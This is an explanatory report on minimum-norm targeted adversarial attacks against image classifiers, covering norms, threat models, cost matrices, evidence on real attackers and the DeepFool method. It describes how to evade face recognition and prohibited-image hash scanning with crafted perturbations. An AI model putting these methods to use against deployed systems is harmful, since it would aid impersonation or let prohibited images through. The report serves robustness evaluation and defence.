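# Minimum-norm targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their safety implications

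## What a minimum-norm targeted attack is

A minimum-norm targeted attack is a search for the smallest change to an image that makes an image classifier output a specific wrong label picked by the attacker. An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it.

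People run such searches on their own models partly because real adversaries might do the same, and partly because finding rare failures this way depends much less on luck than random testing does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

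### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers or, equivalently, a point in 784-dimensional space.

A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function). The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

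pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the first class.

The label depends only on the order of the logits. Doubling all three logits raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 but doesn't change the label of this image or any other. Croce and Hein (2019) conclude from this, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, that rescaling a classifier doesn't change its adversarial examples. A classifier that reports 99% confidence may therefore be fooled by just as small a change to the image as one that reports 60%.

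### The problem, stated exactly

Write x for the original image, f(x) for the label the classifier gives it, t for the target class and δ for the perturbation, a list of additions and subtractions with one entry per pixel value. The problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. It is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points.

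The condition f(x + δ) = t means that the logit of class t is at least as large as every other logit. The nearest image with label t always lies on a decision boundary, where the top two logits are equal, because if t led by any margin, a slightly shorter δ would still work. The remaining condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Without it, the minimum distance found might be smaller than any image file could achieve.

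The targeted distance from x to t is the length of the shortest successful δ. It is zero if the classifier already outputs t for x. Several perturbations may share this minimum length.

For a classifier whose logits are linear in the pixels, simple geometry gives all or most of the answer. For a neural network, no general formula exists. A ReLU network is linear only inside each of an enormous number of small regions, and the linear rule changes from one region to the next. The set of images with label t can be non-convex, meaning that it can have dents or consist of separate pieces. A search that moves step by step towards smaller changes can therefore stop at the nearest point of one piece when another piece is closer to the original image. Croce and Hein describe the version of the problem that accepts any wrong label as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time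 that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Some networks can be handled exactly by rewriting the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, but this takes too much computation for large, normally trained models.

In practice, an attack returns an approximation. If f(x + δ) = t, the true distance is at most the length of δ, but a shorter perturbation may exist. A weak attack that misses it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. For this reason, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a recent evaluation of 30 defended classifiers, treats every distance an attack returns as an upper bound.

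### Where the problem began

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed this problem in nearly the notation above, including the L2 norm and target class. They expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another, but they found the opposite. Their best-known figure shows photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled correctly, each beside an altered copy that looks the same to a human. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The examples were chosen at random. To find them, Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty method, which adds the size of the change to a measure of how far the classifier is from outputting the target.

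Their numbers need converting before anyone sets them beside later ones. They report distortion as a root-mean-square per pixel, which divides the sum of squares by the number of pixel values n before taking the root. The L2 norm omits that division, so

L2 norm = distortion × √n

For one small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training digits to zero was 0.058. Each digit has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 converts this to an L2 norm of about 1.62. The paper does not state which target classes were used for this average, so 1.62 indicates the rough scale but is a poor benchmark for any specific target.

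The relation between average distortion and the L2 norm depends on image size. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, about a ninth of the digit figure. But AlexNet's input has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the same formula applies (the paper states it only for digits), the L2 norm is about 2.5, which is larger than the digit network's 1.62. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the L2 distance as "root-mean-square", although its own formula doesn't divide by n. Pixel scale also affects comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 255, the 1.62 becomes 414.

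The digit experiments also show how much the direction of a change matters. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, an L2 norm of roughly 2.8, caused no errors in the 100-unit network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an L2 norm of roughly 8.4, caused errors on 5% of the images. The perturbations that the search found had an average L2 norm of 1.62 and caused errors on all of them. A classifier that takes a larger perturbation to fool is not necessarily a good one. In the same set of models, a linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues had trained with an extreme penalty on large weights had the greatest distortion, 0.14 or an L2 norm of about 3.9, but it mislabelled 20% of the unaltered test digits.

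### What the L2 norm measures

Two other norms are common in this literature. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change, by any amount. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others change. The L2 norm lies between them, staying small when many pixels change faintly or a very few change strongly. Some changes to a 28-by-28 digit, worked out by hand, show how much the three norms can differ.

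| Change to the digit | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.058 | 784 | 1.62 | 0.058 |
| Two pixels go from black to white | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| A white stroke, 1 pixel wide and 20 tall, moves sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |

The last row is a problem for using the L2 norm to measure visibility. Few people reading the digit would care that the stroke had moved by one pixel, yet the norm is almost four times that of the faint change in the first row. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same objection with slight rotations and shifts, and adds that, conversely, erasing a few important edges can alter what a person sees while remaining a small change in any of these norms. Many researchers adopted pixel norms without much argument. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32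 papers and found that 27 used them, half of those because other papers had. It also tested human subjects on small image changes and argued against pixel norms as a definition of "small", as well as against the more elaborate alternatives it tested.

One reason to still use the L2 norm is that it is exact and anyone can recompute it. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness under such a norm does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but they think a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. On that view, a small distance is strong evidence that a classifier is weak, while a large distance is only mild reassurance. Someone still has to look at the altered images, because two flipped pixels can be obvious if they are in the wrong place.

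### Who attacks, and with what limits

A distance means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each logit responds to each pixel, while in a black-box attack the adversary can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The assumption also suits people who test their own models, since they already have the weights.

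Capability, in this setting, is the size of the change, and there are two ways to handle it. A minimum-norm attack leaves the size open and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε beforehand and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks as a trade-off between the confidence of the error and the size of the change. A minimum-norm solution lies on the decision boundary, where the wrong class barely scores highest, while a fixed-budget solution generally uses the whole budget to maximize the wrong class's lead.

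One run of a minimum-norm attack gives more information about a model's robustness than one run of a fixed-budget attack. Suppose that a minimum-norm attack on four correctly labelled images finds distances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.5 to the nearest error. Robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly labelled under any change up to a given size (the budget), is then 75% at a budget of 0.5, 50% at 1.0 and 25% at 2.0. A fixed-budget attack at 0.5 would have produced only the 75% figure. Robust accuracy at a single budget can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from the customary value, 17 of the 20 defended models they tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

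### Targeted and untargeted distance

The adversary's goal decides what counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the chosen class t. An untargeted attack succeeds if it outputs any wrong class. Write d_t(x) for the targeted distance to class t and c for the correct class. A perturbation causes an error exactly when it produces one of the classes other than c, so the successful untargeted perturbations are the union of the successful targeted ones, and the minimum over a union is the smallest of the separate minima:

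untargeted distance = min over all t ≠ c of d_t(x)

Every targeted distance is therefore at least as large as the untargeted one, but the untargeted distance sets no upper limit on any of them. An image of a 4 might lie 1.1 from the nearest image that the classifier labels 9 and 3.0 from the nearest it labels 0, and the 3.0 could not be inferred from the untargeted distance of 1.1. The identity also means that a fast exact method for the targeted problem would solve the untargeted one with one run per wrong class, so the targeted problem cannot be easy if the untargeted one is hard.

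All this holds for true distances, but attacks return estimates. Carlini and Wagner remark that an untargeted attack is a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. If the best targeted run finds a smaller distance than the untargeted run, the untargeted run has missed a closer adversarial example.

Carlini and Wagner also set the usual conventions for choosing t. In their average case, the target is a wrong class drawn uniformly at random. For the other two cases, they attack every wrong class and report the easiest as the best case and the hardest as the worst case, from the attacker's point of view. The best-case distance equals the untargeted distance, so it is zero on images the classifier already gets wrong. On ImageNet, they saved time by sampling 100 of the 999 wrong classes for each image, which can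 overstate the best-case distance and understate the worst-case distance.

None of these conventions gives the distance to one specific error that someone has reason to fear. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Such a defender needs d_t with "benign" as the target class t.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

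"Targeted" has a second use in the literature, which can distort that figure. Some attacks aim at a class only to steer the search, then accept any misclassification they find. The targeted version of FAB, the boundary-following attack that Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, works this way. The standard version computes gradients for every class at each step, which is slow and uses a lot of memory when there are a thousand classes. The targeted version follows only the boundary between the correct class and one other. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a widely used test suite that includes this version of FAB and a second attack with a targeted loss. AutoAttack aims each of them at nine classes but reports untargeted robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues (2026) likewise accept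 any misclassification from runs aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

For untargeted measurement this is sensible, since aiming at several classes finds errors that a single search would miss. Nine targets cover every wrong answer when there are ten classes, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. However, the distance such a run returns need not bound d_t. A run that starts from a 4 and targets class 0 may cross into the region classified as 9 on the way, and the software will record the distance to that region as a success. Checking the label of the final image reveals the mistake but doesn't always fix it, because a program that keeps only the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation may already have discarded one with a larger perturbation that did reach 0. The search therefore has to use f(x + δ) = t as its test for success.

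## Deciding which wrong answers would do harm

A classifier with ten classes can make 90 different errors, because an image from any class can receive any of nine wrong labels. With a thousand classes, there are 999,000. Most of these errors would benefit nobody, so an assessment starts by listing the wrong outputs that someone would gain from and who would be harmed by each. That list determines which distances are worth measuring.

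The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the relevant terms in its current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended task and produce the predictions an adversary wants. An evasion attack does this by altering the inputs to a model already in use, and it can be targeted or untargeted, as defined earlier. A stranger who tricks a camera into identifying them as an authorised employee has therefore carried out an evasion attack, although in everyday speech evasion means escaping notice. The taxonomy says that the acceptable level of risk depends on the application and doesn't recommend one, so whoever deploys a classifier has to list the harmful outputs.

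### Faces and image hashes

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition neural network misidentify the wearer. They distinguish impersonation, in which the wearer wants to be recognized as a specific other person, from dodging, in which any other person will do. An impersonator might unlock someone else's phone, while a dodger might be hiding from surveillance for criminal reasons or might simply object to face recognition in shops.

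Image-hash scanning has a similar pair of errors. A scanning service computes a short fingerprint of each image, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited images. Some systems require an exact match and others accept a near one. This is not strictly a classifier, but it also gives one of a fixed set of answers, match or no match. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) forced the error that lets a prohibited image through, and reports successfully altering more than 99.9% of images while preserving their content. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes the opposite error, in which an adversary makes and spreads harmless images that the system mistakes for prohibited ones, in order to set off many false alarms.

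| Wrong output | Who gains | Who bears the loss | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's face unlocks a phone | The intruder | The phone's owner | Not at first, since the phone records a normal login |
| A known face gets any other name | The person avoiding recognition | Whoever relies on the cameras, and perhaps the person wrongly named | Seldom, since no alert appears |
| A prohibited image gets through | The person sharing it | The people it depicts, and the service | Seldom, since no alert appears |
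| A harmless image counts as prohibited | Someone who wants to cause false alarms | The person reported, and the staff who review reports | Yes, if someone opens the image |

The two scanning errors also trade off against each other. A service could catch more altered copies by accepting looser matches, but *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* estimates that thresholds loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly every day. Someone who listed only missed detections as harmful might choose such a threshold and shift the harm to people who had shared nothing prohibited.

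Dodging can also hurt a bystander, because a classifier that always outputs a name will file the dodger's picture under somebody else's. Operators can avoid this by setting a minimum probability below which the system gives no name, an option that Sharif and colleagues mention. On the decision boundary the top two classes are tied, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. If the threshold is higher than that, the system won't name an impersonator who barely reaches the boundary, and the targeted distance understates the change an impersonator needs.

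### Are targeted errors more dangerous?

Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their paper because they considered them strictly less powerful than targeted ones. They are right about ability, since an attacker who can make a classifier output any chosen class can also make it output a wrong one. The claim that targeted attacks do more harm needs further support, and there are two good arguments for it.

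A targeted attack lets the attacker choose the consequence. Suppose a door camera knows 1,000 people and opens for ten of them. If one of the other 990 causes a random misidentification, and every wrong name is equally likely, the door opens about 1% of the time. An attacker who can choose the name gets in every time the attack works. A well-chosen wrong answer can also survive later checks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice models form part of larger pipelines. If the next stage compares the camera's output with the staff rota, the name of someone due at work will pass, but a random name may not.

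A plausible label doesn't defeat every check, though. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning and other techniques in several layers, all of which an attacker has to pass. Some layers may rely on evidence that the forged label doesn't affect. An attacker also can't always get the most plausible label. In the eyeglass experiments, a white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, but a guard who saw her name on a screen would not have been fooled. Another man passed as a male actor, Clive Owen, only 16.13% of the time.

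These results also bear on the reply that targeted changes are larger, since an attacker who can make only limited changes may dodge recognition but fail to impersonate someone. All three people who wore the glasses dodged recognition at least 80% of the time, while their success at impersonation ranged from 16.13% to 88%. Three people with randomly chosen targets are too few to show what is typical, but their results show that success at one impersonation doesn't reliably predict success at another.

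The more serious reply is that, for some harms, the attacker doesn't need a particular label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Any result other than a copyright match will do. The same goes for someone who uploads compromising pictures of another person to a social network that tries to block them. In these cases the harm comes from the system failing to flag the content, so being able to choose which wrong label it assigns doesn't help the attacker.

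When a system has only two outputs, each image has only one wrong answer, so the targeted and untargeted distances are equal. One of the two possible errors can still do much more harm than the other. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one spam message through. The assessor therefore has to choose which class the starting image comes from.

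Targeted errors are more dangerous when a system acts on the specific answer it gives, for example by opening a door for a named person or paying a stated amount. When a system acts only on alarms, the most dangerous error is the one that most easily prevents an alarm.

### When any of several targets will do

Many attackers fall between these cases. Gilmer and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who wants to enter a building may be content to pass as any permitted person. A forger may likewise be content with any larger amount. Similarly, if a camera system raises an alert for any of 20 banned people, one of them can't avoid the alert by being mistaken for another.

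Write S for the set of wrong classes that would serve the attacker. The relevant distance is the smallest targeted distance over that set:

d_S(x) = min over all t in S of d_t(x)

If S contains one class, this is the ordinary targeted distance. If S contains every wrong class, it is the untargeted distance. Otherwise it lies between the two:

untargeted distance ≤ d_S(x) ≤ d_t(x) for every t in S

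Adding a class to S can lower d_S but never raise it. For a fixed classifier, an attacker can therefore open a door that admits 500 people at least as easily as one that admits only five of them. The same applies to the false-alarm attack on image scanning, because a harmless image can cause an alarm by matching any entry on the list, which can be long.

To estimate d_S, an assessor can run a targeted attack toward each label in S and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. A run should count as successful if it produces any label in S, so a run aimed at 7 that ends at 9 counts if both labels would serve the attacker.

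Attackers may also be able to choose the starting image. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, a group of banned people wants to get any one of its members past the cameras. The group would send whichever member is easiest to disguise, so the relevant distance is the smallest one from any member's face to any of the targets. An average over randomly chosen faces would make the system look safer against this group than it is.

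### Putting costs on errors

A set S treats all harmful errors alike, whereas a cost matrix can weight them differently. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each output label, and the entry C_jk is the harm assigned to giving an image from class j the label k. Entries are zero for correct answers and for errors that don't matter.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used such matrices to define robustness so that only harmful misclassifications count against the classifier. With a matrix of zeros and ones, an image is cost-sensitive robust at a given budget if no perturbation within that budget can cause a misclassification with a cost of one. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images for which their method cannot prove this, counting only images from classes with at least one costly error.

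A classifier's overall robustness can differ greatly from its robustness to the particular errors that would do harm. Zhang and Evans trained a digit classifier to resist errors of every kind under perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 0.2. Their method could not rule out some error on 13.80% of the test digits. It could not rule out a 0 becoming a 2 for 0.92% of the zeros, or a 4 becoming a 9 for 10.08% of the fours.

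For costs other than zero and one, Zhang and Evans define a robust cost. For each image they add up the costs of all the labels they cannot rule out, then average over the images from classes with a costly error. One of their matrices, loosely based on a check forger who wants to make a number larger, sets the cost of reading digit j as a larger digit k at (k − j)² and the cost of reading it as a smaller one at zero. Applied to an image of a 3, with distances invented for illustration, the matrix gives:

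| Output | Cost | Targeted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.2 |
| Any other wrong digit | 0 to 16 | above 2.5 |

The untargeted distance is 0.9, but the error at that distance is harmless. The nearest harmful error is at 1.2. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can get the image classified as 5 or 8, so this image adds 4 + 25 = 29 to the robust cost. This sum overstates the harm from one attack, because the altered image receives only one label and the loss is therefore at most 25.

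Expected loss also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that the only other kind of image is an 8 that an attacker can turn into a 9 at a distance of 1.3, with a loss of 1, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average worst loss at a budget of 1.5 is (25 + 1) / 2 = 13. If attackers alter one image in 1,000, the expected loss from attacks is 0.013 per image. If the classifier also misreads 1% of unaltered images, with an average loss of 2, ordinary mistakes add about 0.02 per image and are the bigger problem. If attackers alter one image in 500, the expected loss from attacks rises to 0.026 and attacks become the bigger problem. Comparing the two therefore requires an estimate of the attack rate as well as the cost matrix and the distances.

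*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later extended the idea to the L2 norm. It starts from a method that labels an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies of it. This makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size alters the label. The paper defines safe distances for one harmful label, for a group of harmful labels and for every wrong label. The first is at least as large as the second, and the second is at least as large as the third, which matches the order of the true distances above. Using these safe distances to train and certify classifiers is a defence, which this report covers later.

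The two papers define cost differently. Zhang and Evans define it as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model. Xin and colleagues also speak of potential harm, but they take a cost of zero to mean that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause the error. An error can do harm even if no attacker gains from it. In their test on images of skin lesions, Xin and colleagues assign ten times the cost to calling a malignant lesion benign as to the reverse. That is reasonable as a judgment about harm to patients, but it is hard to name anyone who would gain from forcing the error. And when a scanning system reports a harmless picture, the person harmed is neither the attacker nor the company that deployed the system. It is safer to record the gain, the loss and the person who bears the loss separately, and to build the cost matrix from the losses.

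### Do real attackers need small changes?

The discussion so far assumes that an attacker would bother to search for a small perturbation, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt. They sorted attackers by how freely they can choose their input, from people who must alter a given image undetectably to people who can submit anything, and found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers belong to the first group. The pirate's viewers will tolerate a cropped picture, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the changes. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone who needs to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with glasses that fool only the machine.

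They also showed that an obvious change can fool a classifier with little effort. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit and tested a digit classifier that had withstood many published attacks within its L-infinity limit. People could still read the digits, but the median number of attempts before the classifier made an error was six. An attacker can also leave the images unchanged and wait for the classifier to misclassify one.

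Both shortcuts work best when the attacker will accept any error. If a classifier misreads 1% of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong classes, an attacker waits for about 100 images on average to get some error, but about 900 to get a particular wrong class. The other alternatives that Gilmer and colleagues describe, such as the disguise, give the attacker control over the result, so the objection still applies to targeted attacks, though less strongly than their experiment alone might suggest.

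Apruzzese and colleagues looked at what attackers actually do. In a 2023 talk on their paper, they reported that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, contained no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose image-based detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Human analysts handle the pages on which the detector is uncertain. According to the summary by Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of 4,600 such pages were adversarial, and their makers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. None of them seemed to have run an optimisation. Similarly, in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team relied only on its knowledge of web pages and needed 320 queries.

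The empty incident database is weak evidence because an attack that looks like an ordinary mistake will rarely enter a public record as an attack. The phishing data are better because they come from real traffic. Minimum-norm attacks should show up among the uncertain cases, since their results lie on the decision boundary, where the detector is least sure. But attackers who pushed their pages well past the boundary would have been missed. Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious, and end their talk by answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

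More recent work has not overturned their finding. The real-world cases in the 2025 NIST taxonomy include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a service used by US state agencies, in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes, images or videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues to show that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It did not include a new search for incidents.

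The ID.me cases support part of the argument for studying targeted attacks. These people wanted one specific wrong answer, that the person in front of the camera was the one on the document, and a random error would have been useless to them. However, they didn't need to keep their changes small, and demonstrations by researchers cannot show that other real attackers do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It found that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and that others were carried out without malice by academics, with no evident reason for anyone else to attempt them.

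The best reason to expect attackers to make only small changes is that a person may also look at the image. Sharif and colleagues wanted their glasses to go unnoticed by anyone at the scene or watching the camera feed. An inconspicuous attack passes a quick inspection and lets the wearer blame the machine if caught. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can make an attack easier to deny and keep it usable for longer, and dispute only that attackers require it.

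How much an attacker gains from making a change subtle depends on what people see. If a reviewer sees the image and the classifier's answer together, even an invisible change won't hide the attack, because a clean 3 labelled 8 is plainly a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues make much the same point about check fraud, saying that a bank that compares the amount with the picture will reverse the payment. A hidden change is useful when people inspect the image for tampering but rely on the classifier to read it. Examples include guards who look out for disguises while a camera identifies who is on the list, and bank staff and election workers if they examine the paper but take the amount or the vote from the classifier.

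Even then, the image usually only has to look ordinary. A guard who has never seen the visitor before has nothing to compare the glasses with, so the change can be large in the L2 norm as long as it looks natural. A close match matters when someone has or remembers the original. For each harmful output on the list, the assessor should therefore note who will see the altered image, whether they can compare it with the original, and whether they will see the classifier's answer beside it.

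## Finding the smallest change for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, in which every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the distance from an image to a chosen target class can be computed exactly. The linear case also matters for neural networks, because several attacks treat the network as linear around the current image, solve the linear problem, move the image and repeat.

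### Two classes

With two classes, only the difference between their logits matters. Write it as

g(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per pixel value, and w·x multiplies each weight by its pixel value and adds up the results. The classifier outputs the first class when g(x) is positive and the second when it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0.

To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ has to cancel the first class's lead, so w·δ = −g(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that |w·δ| is never larger than ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂. It follows that

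‖δ‖₂ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

and only a perturbation that points straight along w, or directly against it, is as short as this. The smallest change is

δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂²

This is the formula taught in school for the distance from a point to a plane. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) describes the attack as a projection of the image onto the boundary. The distance is the lead divided by how steeply the lead changes with the pixels. Doubling w and b doubles both the lead and its steepness, so the distance stays the same.

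### More than two classes

An image leaves its original class as soon as any other class catches up. With linear logits, an untargeted attack can therefore apply the formula to each rival class and keep the shortest result. To reach a target class t, the logit of t has to catch up with all the others at once:

(w_t − w_j)·δ ≥ z_j(x) − z_t(x) for every j ≠ t

Each condition confines δ to one side of a plane, a half-space. The target's region is the intersection of these half-spaces, a polyhedron (a flat-sided shape), and the smallest targeted change moves the image to its projection, the nearest point in that region. Finding this projection is a quadratic programme because it minimises a squared length subject to linear inequalities. The pixel limits add two more inequalities per pixel value. The region may be empty, in which case no change produces the target. Otherwise, because the region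 is convex, it has a single nearest point, and a search can't get stuck at a worse one.

A classifier with two pixels and three classes shows how the targeted answer can differ from the simple formula. Ignore the pixel limits, and suppose that the logits after a change (δ₁, δ₂) are

z_A = 3 + δ₁ − 4δ₂

z_B = 2.4

z_T = 4δ₁

The unchanged image belongs to class A, and the target is T.

| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L2 norm | z_A | z_B | z_T | Highest score |
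|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | A |
| (−0.035, 0.141) | 0.146 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.14 | A and B tie |
| (0.36, 0.48) | 0.600 | 1.44 | 2.4 | 1.44 | B |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.600 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | A |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.671 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | All three tie |

The nearest error is class B, at a distance of 0.146. For T to score at least as high as A, 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ must be at least 3. By the point-to-plane formula, the smallest change that achieves this is (0.36, 0.48), with a norm of 0.600, but B then scores higher than both A and T. For T to score at least as high as B, δ₁ must be at least 0.6. The smallest change that achieves this is (0.6, 0), which also has a norm of 0.600 but leaves the image in class A. The smallest change that meets both conditions is (0.6, 0.3), where the two planes cross, and its norm is √0.45 = 0.671. All three classes tie there, and lengthening the change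 by 2% gives T the highest score.

A short check confirms that no other point is closer. T gains fastest on A in the direction (3, 4) and fastest on B in the direction (4, 0), and the answer is a mixture of the two:

(0.6, 0.3) = 0.075 × (3, 4) + 0.09375 × (4, 0)

A δ that meets the conditions is the smallest one if and only if it is such a mixture, where no multiplier is negative and only classes that tie with the target have positive multipliers. Finding δ therefore reduces to finding one multiplier for each rival class.

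### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the small distances for real images to the number of pixels. If a linear score has n weights with an average magnitude of m, and every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows with n, although no pixel moves by more than ε.

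Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and the original class leads by 2. An image with 784 pixel values then needs a change of 0.026 per value, an L2 norm of 0.71. An image with 150,528 pixel values needs only 0.00013 per value, a norm of 0.05. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 28 for the small image and 388 for the large one. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did far less damage than a smaller perturbation found by a search.

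The illustration keeps the weights and the lead fixed as the image grows. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/√n while the lead stays fixed, ‖w‖₂ and the L2 distance don't change. So a large number of pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This change is large by the L2 measure, with a norm of 7 if all 784 pixels move by the full amount, so the test shows the effect of aligned changes more clearly than it shows how small they can be. A neural network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images changed by the same amount per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness with linear models because designers build them from nearly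 linear parts, which are easier to train. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Attack designers still rely on part of this account. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) justifies its method on the grounds that the decision boundaries of modern networks curve little near typical images. The larger claim, that linearity is the main cause of the problem, has weaker support. The same paper compares an ordinary network with one trained on attacked images to make it more robust. The robust network was more linear, scoring 1.7 rather than 74 on a measure of curvature relative to steepness. Its average gradient norm was also lower, at 0.4 rather than 9.5. The gradient norm takes the place of ‖w‖₂ in the distance formula, so a smaller value means a larger distance. On this evidence, steepness explains more than linearity does about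 why a network is easy to fool, though linearity makes the direction of the attack easy to find.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the linear formula into an attack on neural networks. At the current image, the algorithm computes every logit and its gradient, and uses the gradients in place of the linear classifier's weights. For each class other than the original one, it divides the gap between the two logits by the norm of the difference between their gradients. The result would be the exact distance to the boundary if the network were linear. The algorithm moves the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the logits and gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary.

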